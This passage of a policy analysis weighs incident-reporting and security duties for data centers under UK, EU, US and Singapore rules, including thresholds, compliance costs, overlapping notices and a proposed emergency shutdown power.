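Neither regime requires the operator to prove an attack before reporting, since an accidental cooling failure of the same size also counts. This is useful because it can take weeks to find out why chillers stopped, as it did in Sydney. The first UK notice needs only the operator's name, the service and brief details, so it shouldn't take a technician away from the chillers.

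The UK bill serves tenants less well. They would immediately notice their servers going down, but might not be officially told that an intruder was responsible until after the 72-hour notice. Meanwhile, the intruder could try the same contractor's login at a tenant's other site.

The outcome changes if an AI company owns the site and uses it only to train its own models. In the UK, the company would have to report the attack to Ofcom, because the site's 20 megawatts is above the enterprise threshold. In the EU, it would have no duty as a data center provider. In the US, a listed company would have to disclose the attack only if investors would consider it important, and a few hours of lost training might not qualify.

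### Whether binding duties are worth the cost

An owner deciding how much to spend on security mostly considers its own losses. By the estimate in the previous section, preventing one ten-hour outage per decade in a 2-megawatt hall is worth about $3,200 a year to an owner whose hall works alone. The tenants' customers can lose far more. In July 2022, two data centers serving a London hospital trust failed in a heatwave. The factsheet *Data centres* reports that most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down and that the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. It also reports that ten operators earn 80% of UK data center revenue, so one company's weak controls could affect many services.

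This is the best argument for binding duties, though the bill might not have covered the hospital's data centers. If the trust ran them only for itself, each would have needed 10 megawatts to qualify, far more than a hospital is likely to use. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron to let Ofcom bring a site of any size under the bill if its failure would seriously affect the economy or society. That would fit the argument better than a megawatt limit does. The argument is weaker for a site that only trains its owner's models, because most of the loss falls on the owner, unless the site is large enough to disturb the grid.

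Reporting could also warn other users of a faulty product, which AWS's public summary of the Tokyo failure did not do. The UK bill would let the regulator share details of an incident, with confidential information removed, so that other regulated companies can prevent similar ones. In the US, the American Security Project says information about physical break-ins at data centers is scarce because reporting is not mandatory.

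The first objection is cost, and Lee reports that members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the rules would drive investment to neighboring countries and whether owners of older sites would get help with upgrades. Upgrades are hardest for those owners because their controllers may not support authentication. Across the US, the sums look modest. American Security Project estimates that AI data centers need an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030, which is 0.4% of the $500 billion for computing. This is a national estimate from an advocate of regulation, so it is a poor guide to what an old colocation site would pay.

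Overlap between regimes is a more practical problem. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs who are handling UK and EU regimes at once. If an intruder used one contractor's login to disrupt sites in London and Frankfurt, the operator would have to file four notices within three days, and possibly a fifth to CISA. Governments can reduce this work without weakening the duties. Singapore plans to make IMDA the main contact where its two reporting regimes overlap, and the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025.

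The UK definition could add to the paperwork because it includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing those words, but without them Ofcom might never hear about an intruder whom staff removed from a BMS just before the cooling would have failed. A narrower test, such as whether the intruder became able to send commands, would exclude trivial reports without losing the valuable ones.

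Operators can also comply with the law without being secure. The UK bill and NIS2 both require "appropriate and proportionate" measures, a phrase flexible enough that an operator might satisfy it with policies and a list of equipment. An audit of product features would have missed that the firmware checks at the Polish energy sites were unused. Regulators would learn more by asking how the cooling performed in a test with the BMS disconnected.

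A badly designed duty could create a new way to attack a site. A House of Lords amendment from Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron would let ministers order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency and make operators install the equipment needed to comply. If that equipment were a remote switch, it would give intruders another emergency power-off to target. Sending the order over a secure channel to staff, who would then cut the power by hand, would avoid this.
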